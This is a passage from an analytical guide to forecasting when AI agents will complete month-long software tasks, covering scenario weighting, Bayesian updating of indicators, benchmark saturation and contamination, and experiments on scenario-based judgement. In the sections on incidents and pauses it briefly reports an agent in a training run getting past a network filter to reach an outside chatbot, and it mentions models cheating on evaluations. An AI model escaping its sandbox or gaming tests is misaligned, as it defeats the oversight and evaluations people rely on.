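The running example uses illustrative weights, set by judgement, of 0.25 for the slow scenario, 0.55 for the trend scenario and 0.20 for the fast scenario. The slow scenario has more weight than the fast one because chip production will probably limit compute at some point, while the fast scenario typically needs another advance as large as the first reasoning models. Each weight applies to a scenario's whole band of growth rates, which is much more likely than the detailed story that illustrates it.

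The central date falls before the end of 2028 in the trend and fast scenarios, and after it in the slow scenario. The simplest estimate of the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 is therefore 0.55 + 0.20, or 75%.

This estimate treats the date within each scenario as certain, which it clearly isn't. The starting value could be off by a doubling or more, growth could fall anywhere in the band, and good environments could be scarce or plentiful. A better estimate gives every scenario its own spread and then averages:

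$$P(T \le t) = \sum_s w_s\,P(T \le t \mid s)$$

Here $T$ is the arrival date, $w_s$ is the weight of scenario $s$, and the last term is the chance of arrival by date $t$ in that scenario.

Suppose that in each scenario there is an 80% chance that the wait from January 2027 is between half and twice the central estimate. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale, then gives a probability for every date. The slow scenario also includes treaties, wars and complete halts, so a fifth of its weight goes to futures in which the milestone doesn't arrive by the end of 2030.

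| Milestone reached by the end of | Slow | Trend | Fast | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 30% | 56% | 29% |
| 2028 | 36% | 78% | 93% | 70% |
| 2029 | 59% | 93% | 99% | 86% |
| 2030 | 70% | 98% | over 99% | 91% |

The chance of reaching the autonomy level by the end of 2028 falls only slightly, from 75% to 70%, because the trend scenario may miss the deadline and the slow one may meet it, and these errors partly cancel. The median date is May 2028.

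The result is less sensitive to the weights than one might expect from the dispute about them. If a sceptic changed them to 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15, the chance for the end of 2028 would be 65%. The assumed spread within each scenario also matters a good deal, and it is as much a judgement as the weights are.

The gap between the fast and slow dates understates the uncertainty and is not a confidence interval. The central dates run from December 2027 to February 2029, about 14 months. In the weighted forecast, only about half of the probability lies between them, and the middle 80% runs from August 2027 to August 2030. The gap is too narrow because the scenarios vary the drivers but share the same starting value and the same rule for converting compute into pace. If METR's figure for Mythos Preview is too high, all three dates are too early. The gap also depends on which examples the group picked.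 Illustrating the slow scenario with 10x growth instead of 7.5x would have narrowed the gap without any new evidence about AI.

### From capability to use

All these dates are for self-contained tasks with clear success criteria. Ordinary work comes later, and the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the delay. Naam found a 33-fold gap between METR-based horizons and OpenAI's internal work, which is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the gap stays the same, the trend scenario's date moves from April 2028 to the end of 2029 for research work like OpenAI's.

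Naam argues that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's figures give him some support. From March to October 2026, OpenAI estimates, its agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through each pair of points gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
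|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents got much better at tasks they had usually failed, but by this calculation they barely improved at the reliability the milestone requires. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend a curve to tasks far shorter than those it was based on. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. Still, if the 19-month pace were real and lasted, month-long research tasks at 80% reliability would be about 15 years away. For forecasts about ordinary work, the 20-month delay is better treated as closer to a minimum than to a central estimate.

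Other kinds of work need their own starting values and doubling times. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold difference equals 3.3 doublings, or 13 months with a four-month doubling time.

Companies also need time to adopt a system that works, so the forecaster adds a range for this delay to the range for capability. If a typical firm took between six months and two years to reorganise its work, the trend scenario's date for actual use would fall between mid-2030 and the end of 2031.

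## Choosing indicators and revising the forecast

The forecaster needs to write down a list of indicators in advance, including how far each would move the weights, to keep the weights and dates in the running example current. Without this list, she can read almost any news as support for the scenario she already prefers.

### What makes an indicator useful

Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides for analysts, describes a good indicator as observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. In a forecast about autonomy, an indicator is observable if someone publishes the figure, and valid if the figure measures unaided work rather than something correlated with it. It is reliable if two people who check it get the same answer, and stable if next year's figure will be comparable with this year's. Ideally, it is also unique, meaning that it appears in only one scenario.

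Few indicators are unique in that strict sense. A more practical measure is an indicator's diagnostic value, the ratio of its probabilities under two scenarios. If an event has an 80% chance in the fast scenario and a 10% chance in the slow one, the ratio is 8, and seeing the event should shift belief considerably toward the fast scenario. If the chances are 80% and 75%, the event is hardly worth recording.

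Among the slides' signs of a hidden drug laboratory, buying acetone in multi-gallon lots is a better indicator than high electricity bills, because many innocent households have high bills but very few buy that much acetone.

An indicator also has to appear early enough to be useful. A scale in slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, runs from less than a week's warning, which is of little use, to more than six months, which leaves time for a planned response. Timeliness and diagnostic value often conflict. For example, the most diagnostic sign that machines can do month-long tasks is a machine doing one, but that gives no warning.

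### Removing signs that every scenario predicts

Record benchmark scores, bigger data centres and more capable models do not distinguish the fast scenario from the slow one, because they also appear in the slow scenario, where the time horizon still doubles about every seven months. Yet these are the signs a group will usually list when asked for evidence of fast progress. A forecaster who ticks them off will grow more confident in the fast scenario without learning anything about which scenario she is in.

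Heuer and Pherson remove such signs with a table called the Indicators Validator. The analysts write mutually exclusive scenarios across the top and candidate indicators down the side. They rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario, on a five-step scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". Then they move the most diagnostic indicators to the top and drop those with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings. For the running example, the table might look like this:

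| Sign, by the end of September 2027 | Slow | Trend | Fast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets a record on a public benchmark | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Drop |
| Large technology companies spend more on AI than a year earlier | Likely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Drop |
| An independent evaluator reports an 80% time horizon of at least 50 hours | Unlikely | Could appear | Likely | Keep |
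| The largest known training run has grown less than 3x in a year | Likely | Could appear | Highly unlikely | Keep |
| A new training method brings a gain as large as the first reasoning models did | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Keep |

The spending row shows how to improve a weak indicator. Spending will probably rise in every scenario, so the forecaster should measure how fast it rises and choose a threshold between the rates expected in the different scenarios.

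The ratings in the table are guesses. The validator can show that a sign is useless given a group's own ratings, but it can't test whether those ratings are right. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that techniques of this kind had received little systematic evaluation.

### Updating the weights

Words like "unlikely" are good enough for sorting indicators but not for revising a probability. For that, the forecaster gives each scenario $s$ a number, $P(E \mid s)$, for the chance of seeing the observation $E$ if that scenario is the true one. Bayes' rule then gives the new weights:

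$$w_s' = \frac{w_s\,P(E \mid s)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(E \mid j)}$$

The new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability of the observation. The denominator adds up these products over all scenarios $j$ so that the new weights sum to one.

The observation here is the 50-hour horizon. On the central paths, the 80% horizon at the end of September 2027 would be about 30 hours in the slow scenario, 50 in the trend scenario and 90 in the fast one. A forecaster might put the chance of a report of at least 50 hours at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, respectively.

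| | Slow | Trend | Fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Chance of the observation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Product | 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.160 | 0.460 |
| New weight | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 |

The slow scenario now has very little weight. If the forecaster just adds the weights of the two scenarios with central dates before the end of 2028, the chance of reaching the milestone by then rises from 75% to about 95%.

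That jump is too big. With the spread of dates within each scenario included, the same new weights move the chance only from 70% to 81%. The result also depends on three probabilities that the forecaster made up:

| Chance of the observation (slow, trend, fast) | New weights | By end of 2028, central dates only | By end of 2028, with spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 95% | 81% |
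| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.10, 0.57, 0.33 | 90% | 79% |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.15, 0.56, 0.29 | 85% | 76% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 | 75% | 70% |

The third row is probably the most realistic. With errors as large as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, an evaluator measuring a true horizon of 30 hours would report at least 50 about a fifth of the time, so 0.1 is too low for the slow scenario. The forecast already assumes that progress within each scenario could be well ahead of or behind its central path. Allowing for both the measurement error and this variation gives roughly 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

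A measured horizon should also change the dates inside each scenario. If the horizon really is 50 hours in September 2027, even the slow scenario's seven-month doublings would reach 167 hours in about September 2028, five months earlier than its original central date. So the forecaster should revise the weights and then recalculate the dates from the new starting value. An overestimated horizon would then make the forecast too early through both the weights and the dates, which is a good reason to wait for a second model before making a large revision.

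If an evaluator tests the leading models and finds a horizon below 50 hours, that result is also evidence. Its chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on the first set of numbers, and the probability for the end of 2028 falls from 70% to 62%. But if nobody publishes a usable measurement, the weights should not change.

### Indicators that move together

Suppose that a week after the 50-hour report, the same model sets a record on Ho and colleagues' combined capability score, and the forecaster considers this result as diagnostic as the first. If she multiplies by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 again, the weights become 0.01, 0.51 and 0.48. A third such result would raise the fast scenario to 0.60, making it the most likely.

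She would be counting one model's success three times. The score and the time horizon are closely correlated, so once she knows the horizon she should expect the record in any scenario. The correct second factor is the chance of the record given both the scenario and the first observation:

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid s) = P(E_1 \mid s)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1, s)$$

If that chance is 0.85 in the slow scenario, 0.90 in the trend scenario and 0.95 in the fast one, the weights become 0.05, 0.59 and 0.36, almost the same as after the first observation.

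Nobody can estimate these conditional probabilities very precisely. A workable rule is to count each new model as one observation about capability, however many tests are run on it, and to count several announcements about the same data centre or funding round as one.

Other people's forecasts need the same caution. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models as a strong signal, but they also point out that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. Many of these forecasters also look at the same METR chart. If the forecast in the running example already uses that chart, adjusting it for the market's reaction to the chart partly counts the same evidence twice.

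### Time horizons and benchmarks

Time horizons are the best single indicator for the running example because they measure nearly the same thing as the milestone. They separate all three scenarios, though poorly in the first few months. In mid-2027 the central paths would still be close together, at 22, 31 and 42 hours. Evaluators usually publish a result weeks after a model's release, and the delay is longer if the developer keeps the model private. The figures can mislead when a test suite lacks hard enough tasks or when models cheat.

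Benchmark scores arrive sooner, often on the day of release, but they lose their diagnostic value quickly. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, is the standard example. When researchers introduced it in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that every new model gets nearly full marks, a high score is equally likely in every scenario, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

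Harder tests only postpone saturation. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommended FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, as an example of a test designed to resist saturation far longer than most. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, up from about 5% for the best model in July 2025. Any indicator that uses a benchmark should therefore have an expiry condition, such as a model scoring above 90% for the first time.

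Contamination can ruin a test well before that. If questions leak into the training data, a model can recall answers instead of working them out. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, and GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time. Contamination makes high scores more likely in the slow scenario. If the chance of a high score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in that scenario but stays at 0.8 in the fast one, the ratio of the fast scenario's chance to the slow scenario's drops from 8 to 2.

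Private benchmarks are better, as long as their questions really are kept secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's results. Some test builders instead replace their questions every month, which limits leaks but makes scores harder to compare over time, because the new questions may differ in difficulty.

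Pherson Associates warn police and intelligence analysts that targets learn which indicators are being watched and change their behavior in response. AI companies do the same openly. Meta, for example, submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one people could download.

The choice of benchmark matters even for a carefully defined milestone. For its "economically useful agents", CFG names GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that require tools, and WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites. Neither tests anything close to a month of software work. CFG's definition of automated AI research names no benchmark, so a forecaster has to find one.

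Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research-engineering tasks, such as those in RE-Bench, that agents complete, but this would be a weak indicator of whether AI is speeding up the entire research process. In the original 2024 RE-Bench experiment, agents beat human experts when both had little time, but the humans gained more from extra hours. A high score therefore shows only that AI can do short pieces of research engineering.

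### Reports from inside the laboratories

Laboratories' reports on how much of their research AI does are mainly useful for distinguishing the fast scenario from the trend scenario, because AI's help with research is one of the things that would accelerate progress. The reports could in principle also arrive early, since a laboratory sees its own agents at work months before outsiders can test the released model, but the laboratory decides whether and when to publish.

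Staff impressions are a poor basis for these reports. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may well have gone, but people's ability to judge their own speed-up probably hasn't improved as much.

Sarma and colleagues argue that a rising share of automated research may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace, as new ideas get harder to find. In that case, even an accurate report of rapid automation would also be likely in the trend scenario. Commit logs and records of agents' experiments would be stronger evidence, particularly if an outside evaluator could compare them with the pace of progress, but laboratories keep most of them private.

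### Compute and spending

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and capital investment as highly robust signals and individual timeline predictions as weak ones. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date.

Compute is an early indicator that distinguishes the slow scenario from the other two. Large data centres take a long time to build, so in most versions of the forecast a shortage of sites or power in 2027 would be visible well over six months before the milestone. Compute is much less useful for telling whether progress is on trend or fast, because the fast scenario typically also needs a large advance in algorithms.

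Spending can be a misleading indicator whether it rises or falls. Investors can pay for far more capacity than developers can use, and a company may use new chips to serve customers instead of training models. If spending fell after a market crash, training might not slow for a year or more, because data centres already under construction would still open.

### Incidents and pauses

Incidents in which AI systems act without permission are weak evidence about the length of task a system can complete, because an agent can break out of a test environment in minutes. The number of incidents also depends on how many agents are running, how closely people watch them and whether companies disclose what they find. If the number of agents doubled and nothing else changed, incidents would probably double too. News of an incident can also take weeks to come out.

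An incident is more informative if investigators publish a record showing that the agent pursued one goal for many hours and recovered from its mistakes. That would be evidence of a long time horizon, but it would still be a single success, chosen because it was alarming. To judge whether agents have reached a milestone set at 80% reliability, forecasters also need to know how often they fail.

Pauses in training are harder to interpret, because they can be evidence for either end of the range. OpenAI paused training at least twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it halted a wider range of work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to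 the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

A developer may pause because its models have improved faster than its safeguards, which is more likely in the fast scenario. But pauses also slow progress, and governments or the public may demand more of them, which is more likely in the slow scenario. If the chance of a pause like September's is 0.5 in the slow scenario, 0.3 in the trend scenario and 0.5 in the fast one, the weights become 0.32, 0.42 and 0.26. The chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 falls only from 70% to 68%, but the range of likely dates widens.

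The length of a pause matters more than the announcement. A short pause at one company, say two weeks, delays that company by about as long, so a forecaster can add the length of the pause to that company's dates. The milestone itself may not be delayed, since a competitor could reach it first. A pause that spread to all the leading developers and lasted most of 2027 would hold back the growth of effective compute and put the world in the slow scenario.

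### Triggers and the review schedule

Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise any assumption of long timelines if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

The software trigger suits the running example but would come late. If "multiweek" means at least two working weeks, the 80% horizon would reach that length, 80 hours, about four months before the month-long milestone in the trend scenario, seven months before it in the slow scenario, and less than three months before it in the fast one. The trigger also needs to specify a success rate, because a system could complete a single multiweek project years before any system completes four out of five.

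The research trigger is more ambiguous. Half of the tasks, half of the staff hours and half of the useful results are three different thresholds, and people could disagree about what "substantially" means for each. An outside evaluator should settle the definition before a laboratory gets close to meeting it.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against letting indicators trigger policies automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, and none of these events alone changed policy dramatically. The advice is sensible for policy, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee, but forecasters can still commit in advance to how an indicator will change their probabilities. Doing so takes little effort and makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

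They argue that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want monitoring to work more like quantitative finance, tracking many imperfect signals in real time. The running example supports the claim about yearly assessments. Its time horizon doubles every four months, so it grows eightfold in a year. A group that met every January would get only one chance to revise the forecast, three months before the trend scenario's central date of April 2028.

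Real-time revision goes too far for a small group, though. Companies report spending every quarter, and a forecaster who adjusts the weights every week will mostly be reacting to noise and to several accounts of the same event. A reasonable schedule would be:

- Every quarter, check each indicator whose deadline has passed and update the weights with the probabilities written in advance.
- Within two weeks of a major event, such as a treaty, a war over Taiwan or an independent result for a much stronger model, hold an extra review.
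- Every year, rerun the validation table, retire saturated benchmarks and add new indicators.

The group should keep every old version of the forecast. In one table, Pherson Associates grade more than 20 signs of political instability in a country they call Zambria over ten successive quarters. A record like that makes a gradual change easy to see, even if no single quarter would have alarmed anybody.

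### When to redraw or abandon the scenarios

Changing the weights is the right response when an observation fits some scenarios better than others, but not when it fits none of them. Suppose an event had a 2% chance in the slow scenario, 5% in the trend scenario and 3% in the fast one, and then happened. Bayes' rule would raise the trend scenario's weight from 0.55 to 0.71, even though the event was very unlikely in all three scenarios. The rule only compares the scenarios on the list, so the forecaster has to check separately whether the list is adequate.

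That check is the total in the updating table, which is the observation's probability under the whole forecast. It was 46% for the 50-hour horizon but is under 4% here. One such surprise isn't enough reason to replace the scenarios. A group that checks five indicators every quarter makes 20 checks a year, so it should expect about one result a year that had only a one-in-twenty chance. Two such results in the same quarter, or a single result with a probability below 1%, would justify new scenarios.

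The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) notes that the first clues to a sudden change are often isolated and irregular, and that analysts hesitate to warn because they fear being wrong or upsetting their group's consensus. It recommends premortems, in which analysts assume their current view has turned out to be wrong and work out why. At the yearly review, the forecasting group could assume that the milestone arrived two years before its earliest date, or five years after its latest. If the most convincing explanation involves a driver missing from the scenarios, such as a shortage of training environments, the group should add that driver.

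Forecasters should also redraw the set of scenarios if one scenario's weight passes 0.9. By then most of the remaining uncertainty lies inside that scenario, and splitting it in two would be more informative than tracking the others as their weights fall.

The group should abandon the set of scenarios if its basic assumptions no longer hold. The running example assumes that growth in effective compute determines how fast the time horizon grows. If, for a whole year, the horizon doubled more than twice as fast or less than half as fast as compute growth implied, the scenarios would no longer help predict dates. The same would be true if developers stopped disclosing enough to estimate effective compute, since nobody could then tell which scenario had happened.

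Even a successful set of scenarios is useful for only a limited time. The forecaster can drop the weights early in 2028, once she knows which scenario occurred. If no system has reached the milestone by then, she can start again from the latest measured horizon, with new scenarios for the remaining years.

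## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

The weights in the running example are judgements. In a real exercise, people would set them after spending weeks writing and discussing stories about the future. Psychologists have found that scenarios get people to consider more possibilities, but that people often end up judging too many of them likely.

### Tetlock's exercises with political experts

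The best-known tests are in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of how well political experts predict events. Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory.

Tetlock then gave experts scenario exercises about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. They worked through increasingly specific ways events could unfold, and he compared the probabilities they gave before and after.

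Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the full set of outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, according to Econlib (2006), the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts raised their probabilities for the outcomes they had imagined without lowering the others to match. They also became more confident in events that never happened.

Foxes made the largest errors when forecasting in their own field. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, adds that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and that it grew with the amount of detail. When Tetlock showed people that their numbers were inconsistent, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved toward the probabilities they had formed during the exercise. The foxes became less accurate. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports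 that the hedgehogs' accuracy stayed the same, because they had dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theory.

This is a problem for anyone using scenarios to forecast machine autonomy, because Tetlock found the most inflated probability estimates when open-minded people described large changes in detail. A sensible organiser would invite open-minded specialists and ask them to do exactly that.

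The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on totals, because a total of 158% is wrong whatever happens. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited. It covers only two countries, and if events in one of them had gone differently, the raised probabilities could have seemed justified.

Tetlock did find one benefit in thinking through how the past could have gone differently. It partly corrected experts' tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. But a forecasting group that keeps its old forecasts in writing can look them up instead.

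### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be likelier than one of them alone. In their most famous problem, students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice at university. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

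Professional forecasters make the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

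A scenario does this at every step. Suppose a forecaster, asked without any preparation, gives the month-long software milestone a 30% chance by the end of 2027. She then reads a scenario in which a developer opens a huge data centre early that year, uses it to train a model on month-long tasks, and passes the evaluator's test in December. She gives the first step an 80% chance, the second 70% if the first happens, and the third 80% if both do:

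$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.45$$

She now gives this one path to the milestone a 45% chance, higher than the 30% she gave the milestone itself. The 30% may have been too low. But if she still believes it, and thinks other paths account for half of it, the probabilities of the three steps must multiply to only 15%. Each step would then have a chance of about 53% if they are equally likely, and the steps of a well-written story usually seem more likely than that.

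Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that they then considered the victory they had imagined more likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) found that the effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. They asked students to imagine catching a disease. Students who read about concrete symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague, hard-to-imagine symptoms thought they were less likely to.

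A breakthrough at a single laboratory is probably easier to picture than a slowdown with many ordinary causes. If so, a group that writes a scenario for each may overestimate how likely the breakthrough is, even if it spends equal time on both.

Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why the totals go wrong in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and the judged probability that $A$ rather than $B$ is true is

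$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where $s$ is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. Splitting a description into parts reminds people of evidence they had overlooked. If $A$ consists of $A_1$ and $A_2$, then

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. Likewise, an expert who splits "Canada breaks up" into several kinds of break-up finds some support for each, and her probabilities add up to more than she would have given the break-up as a whole.

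Forecasters can correct the total of their probabilities afterwards. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted intelligence analysts' probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then averaged them across analysts. These averages were substantially more accurate than the original judgements.

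Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 doesn't remove a bias toward one scenario. Suppose a group writes only the fast scenario in detail and then raises that scenario's weight from 0.20 to 0.50, leaving slow at 0.25 and trend at 0.55. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.30, gives about 0.19 for slow, 0.42 for trend and 0.38 for fast. Without any new evidence, the fast scenario's weight has nearly doubled, and the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 has risen from 29% to 35%.

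It is safer for everyone to write down the scenario weights and the probability of the milestone before anybody drafts a narrative. Anyone who wants to change a weight afterwards should be able to point to a fact they have since learned, such as a chip shortage, and not to how convincing the story was.

### Wider ranges and less framing bias

Some researchers think it is useful that scenarios make the futures they describe seem likelier. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that this bias counters another: people usually make their ranges for uncertain quantities too narrow. A detailed story about an unusual future may lead them to widen the range to include it. In Schoemaker's experiments, business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

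Widening forecast ranges improves calibration only if they were too narrow. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the true date only half the time should widen them, but if they already contain it 90% of the time, widening them makes her calibration worse. Mandel and Tetlock point to studies in which strategic intelligence forecasts were underconfident, so intelligence analysts, for whom the technique was adapted, may not need wider ranges. Widening a range also doesn't necessarily change the central estimate, which is 2028 for both "2027 to 2029" and "2026 to 2030".

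In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure. They gave management students a business decision and compared those who used scenario planning with those who used conventional planning tools. Scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality.

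Their result supports using scenarios to choose between plans. It provides little evidence that scenarios help predict dates, because the experiment didn't compare forecast dates with actual ones. A forecaster could give the same date for every wording of the question and still be wrong by ten years.

Later experiments gave people finished scenarios to read and examined their forecasts. *When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental to Judgmental Demand Forecasts and Production Decisions* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes participants who forecast demand for products and decided how much to make. Some also received optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, and the paper concludes that these can make both the forecasts and the decisions worse. The participants could extrapolate from a record of past demand, as forecasters can from METR's time horizons, and vivid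 stories can draw attention away from such a record.

### Teaching forecasters to use scenarios

The best test of accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then spent the 2011–12 season estimating the chances of real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Whether a machine will reach a milestone by a given date is the same kind of question.

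The researchers scored 85 questions from that season. They used the squared-distance score but summed the errors over every possible answer, so scores ran from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The table shows averages of the published scores, with equal weight given to people who worked alone, people who worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and people in teams.

| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
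|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Over the whole season, people with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically significant. Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week, when it lowered the average score by about 9% (lower is better). This may be because it helps most when people have little information, but the pattern could be due to chance.

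This result looks like the opposite of Tetlock's, although he worked on both studies. The training may explain the difference. It taught people to come up with new futures and use decision trees, but it also warned them against the main errors in the Canadian exercise, which were predicting too much change and giving a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability above 100%. No group learned to build scenarios without these warnings, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the scenarios.

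Probability training was more like the dating method in the running example. It taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and extrapolate quantities that change gradually. In the second season, Mellers and colleagues kept probability training and dropped scenario training. Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training in avoiding biases improved scores by 6% to 11% over the four years of the tournament.

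These questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. A forecast about month-long software tasks may have to cover several years, and the benefit of either kind of training could be larger or smaller over that period. Still, based on the experiment, probability training is the better first choice for a group with an hour to spare.

### How few techniques anyone has tested

Intelligence agencies widely adopted structured techniques before anyone had shown that they worked. In the United States, a 2004 intelligence reform law required analysts to use them. Mandel and Tetlock argue that other countries followed because an influential organisation had endorsed the techniques and nobody wanted to fall behind.

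Richards Heuer, who did more than anyone to promote these techniques, doubted that they needed testing. In 2010 somebody suggested an experiment on his best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several rival explanations. Heuer asked whether common sense wasn't enough. He added that he would be inclined to ignore any test that didn't replicate exactly how analysts used the technique.

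Artner and colleagues found only a few relevant studies, and their results were mixed. The Joint Military Intelligence College reported two experiments in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, but only in people who had never worked in intelligence. The only tests of scenarios that Artner and colleagues listed were Tetlock's.

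A later experiment was less encouraging. Mandel and Tetlock report that analysts trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses used the technique on a probability problem, while colleagues from the same cohort solved it in their own way. The trained analysts were more prone to the error that support theory predicts, in which the probabilities assigned to the parts of a possibility add up to more than the probability assigned to the whole.

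Mandel and Tetlock suggest noise as one cause of poor results, meaning that different people, or the same person on different days, give different answers to the same problem. Heuer's technique requires analysts to rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation but doesn't define "consistent". One analyst may estimate the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, and another the probability of the explanation given the evidence. The Indicators Validator is less exposed to this problem because analysts using it rate how likely an indicator is in each scenario. People can still disagree about what "likely" means, so a group should have two members fill in the table separately and compare their answers.

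Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of 63 finished intelligence reports, at most 18 of which showed signs of using a structured technique. Those 18 or fewer reports considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. But in one part of the sample, most of the scenario reports didn't explain how their writers had arrived at the scenarios or give concrete indicators for telling which one was coming true. Artner and colleagues judged the reports' reasoning but didn't check whether the predictions came true.

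In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) made what he called a modest attempt to evaluate 12 core techniques. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argued for combining structured techniques with forecasting methods. Their proposal is sensible, but it does not test whether the combination works. The running example follows it by attaching probabilities to scenarios.

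### Whether accuracy is the right standard

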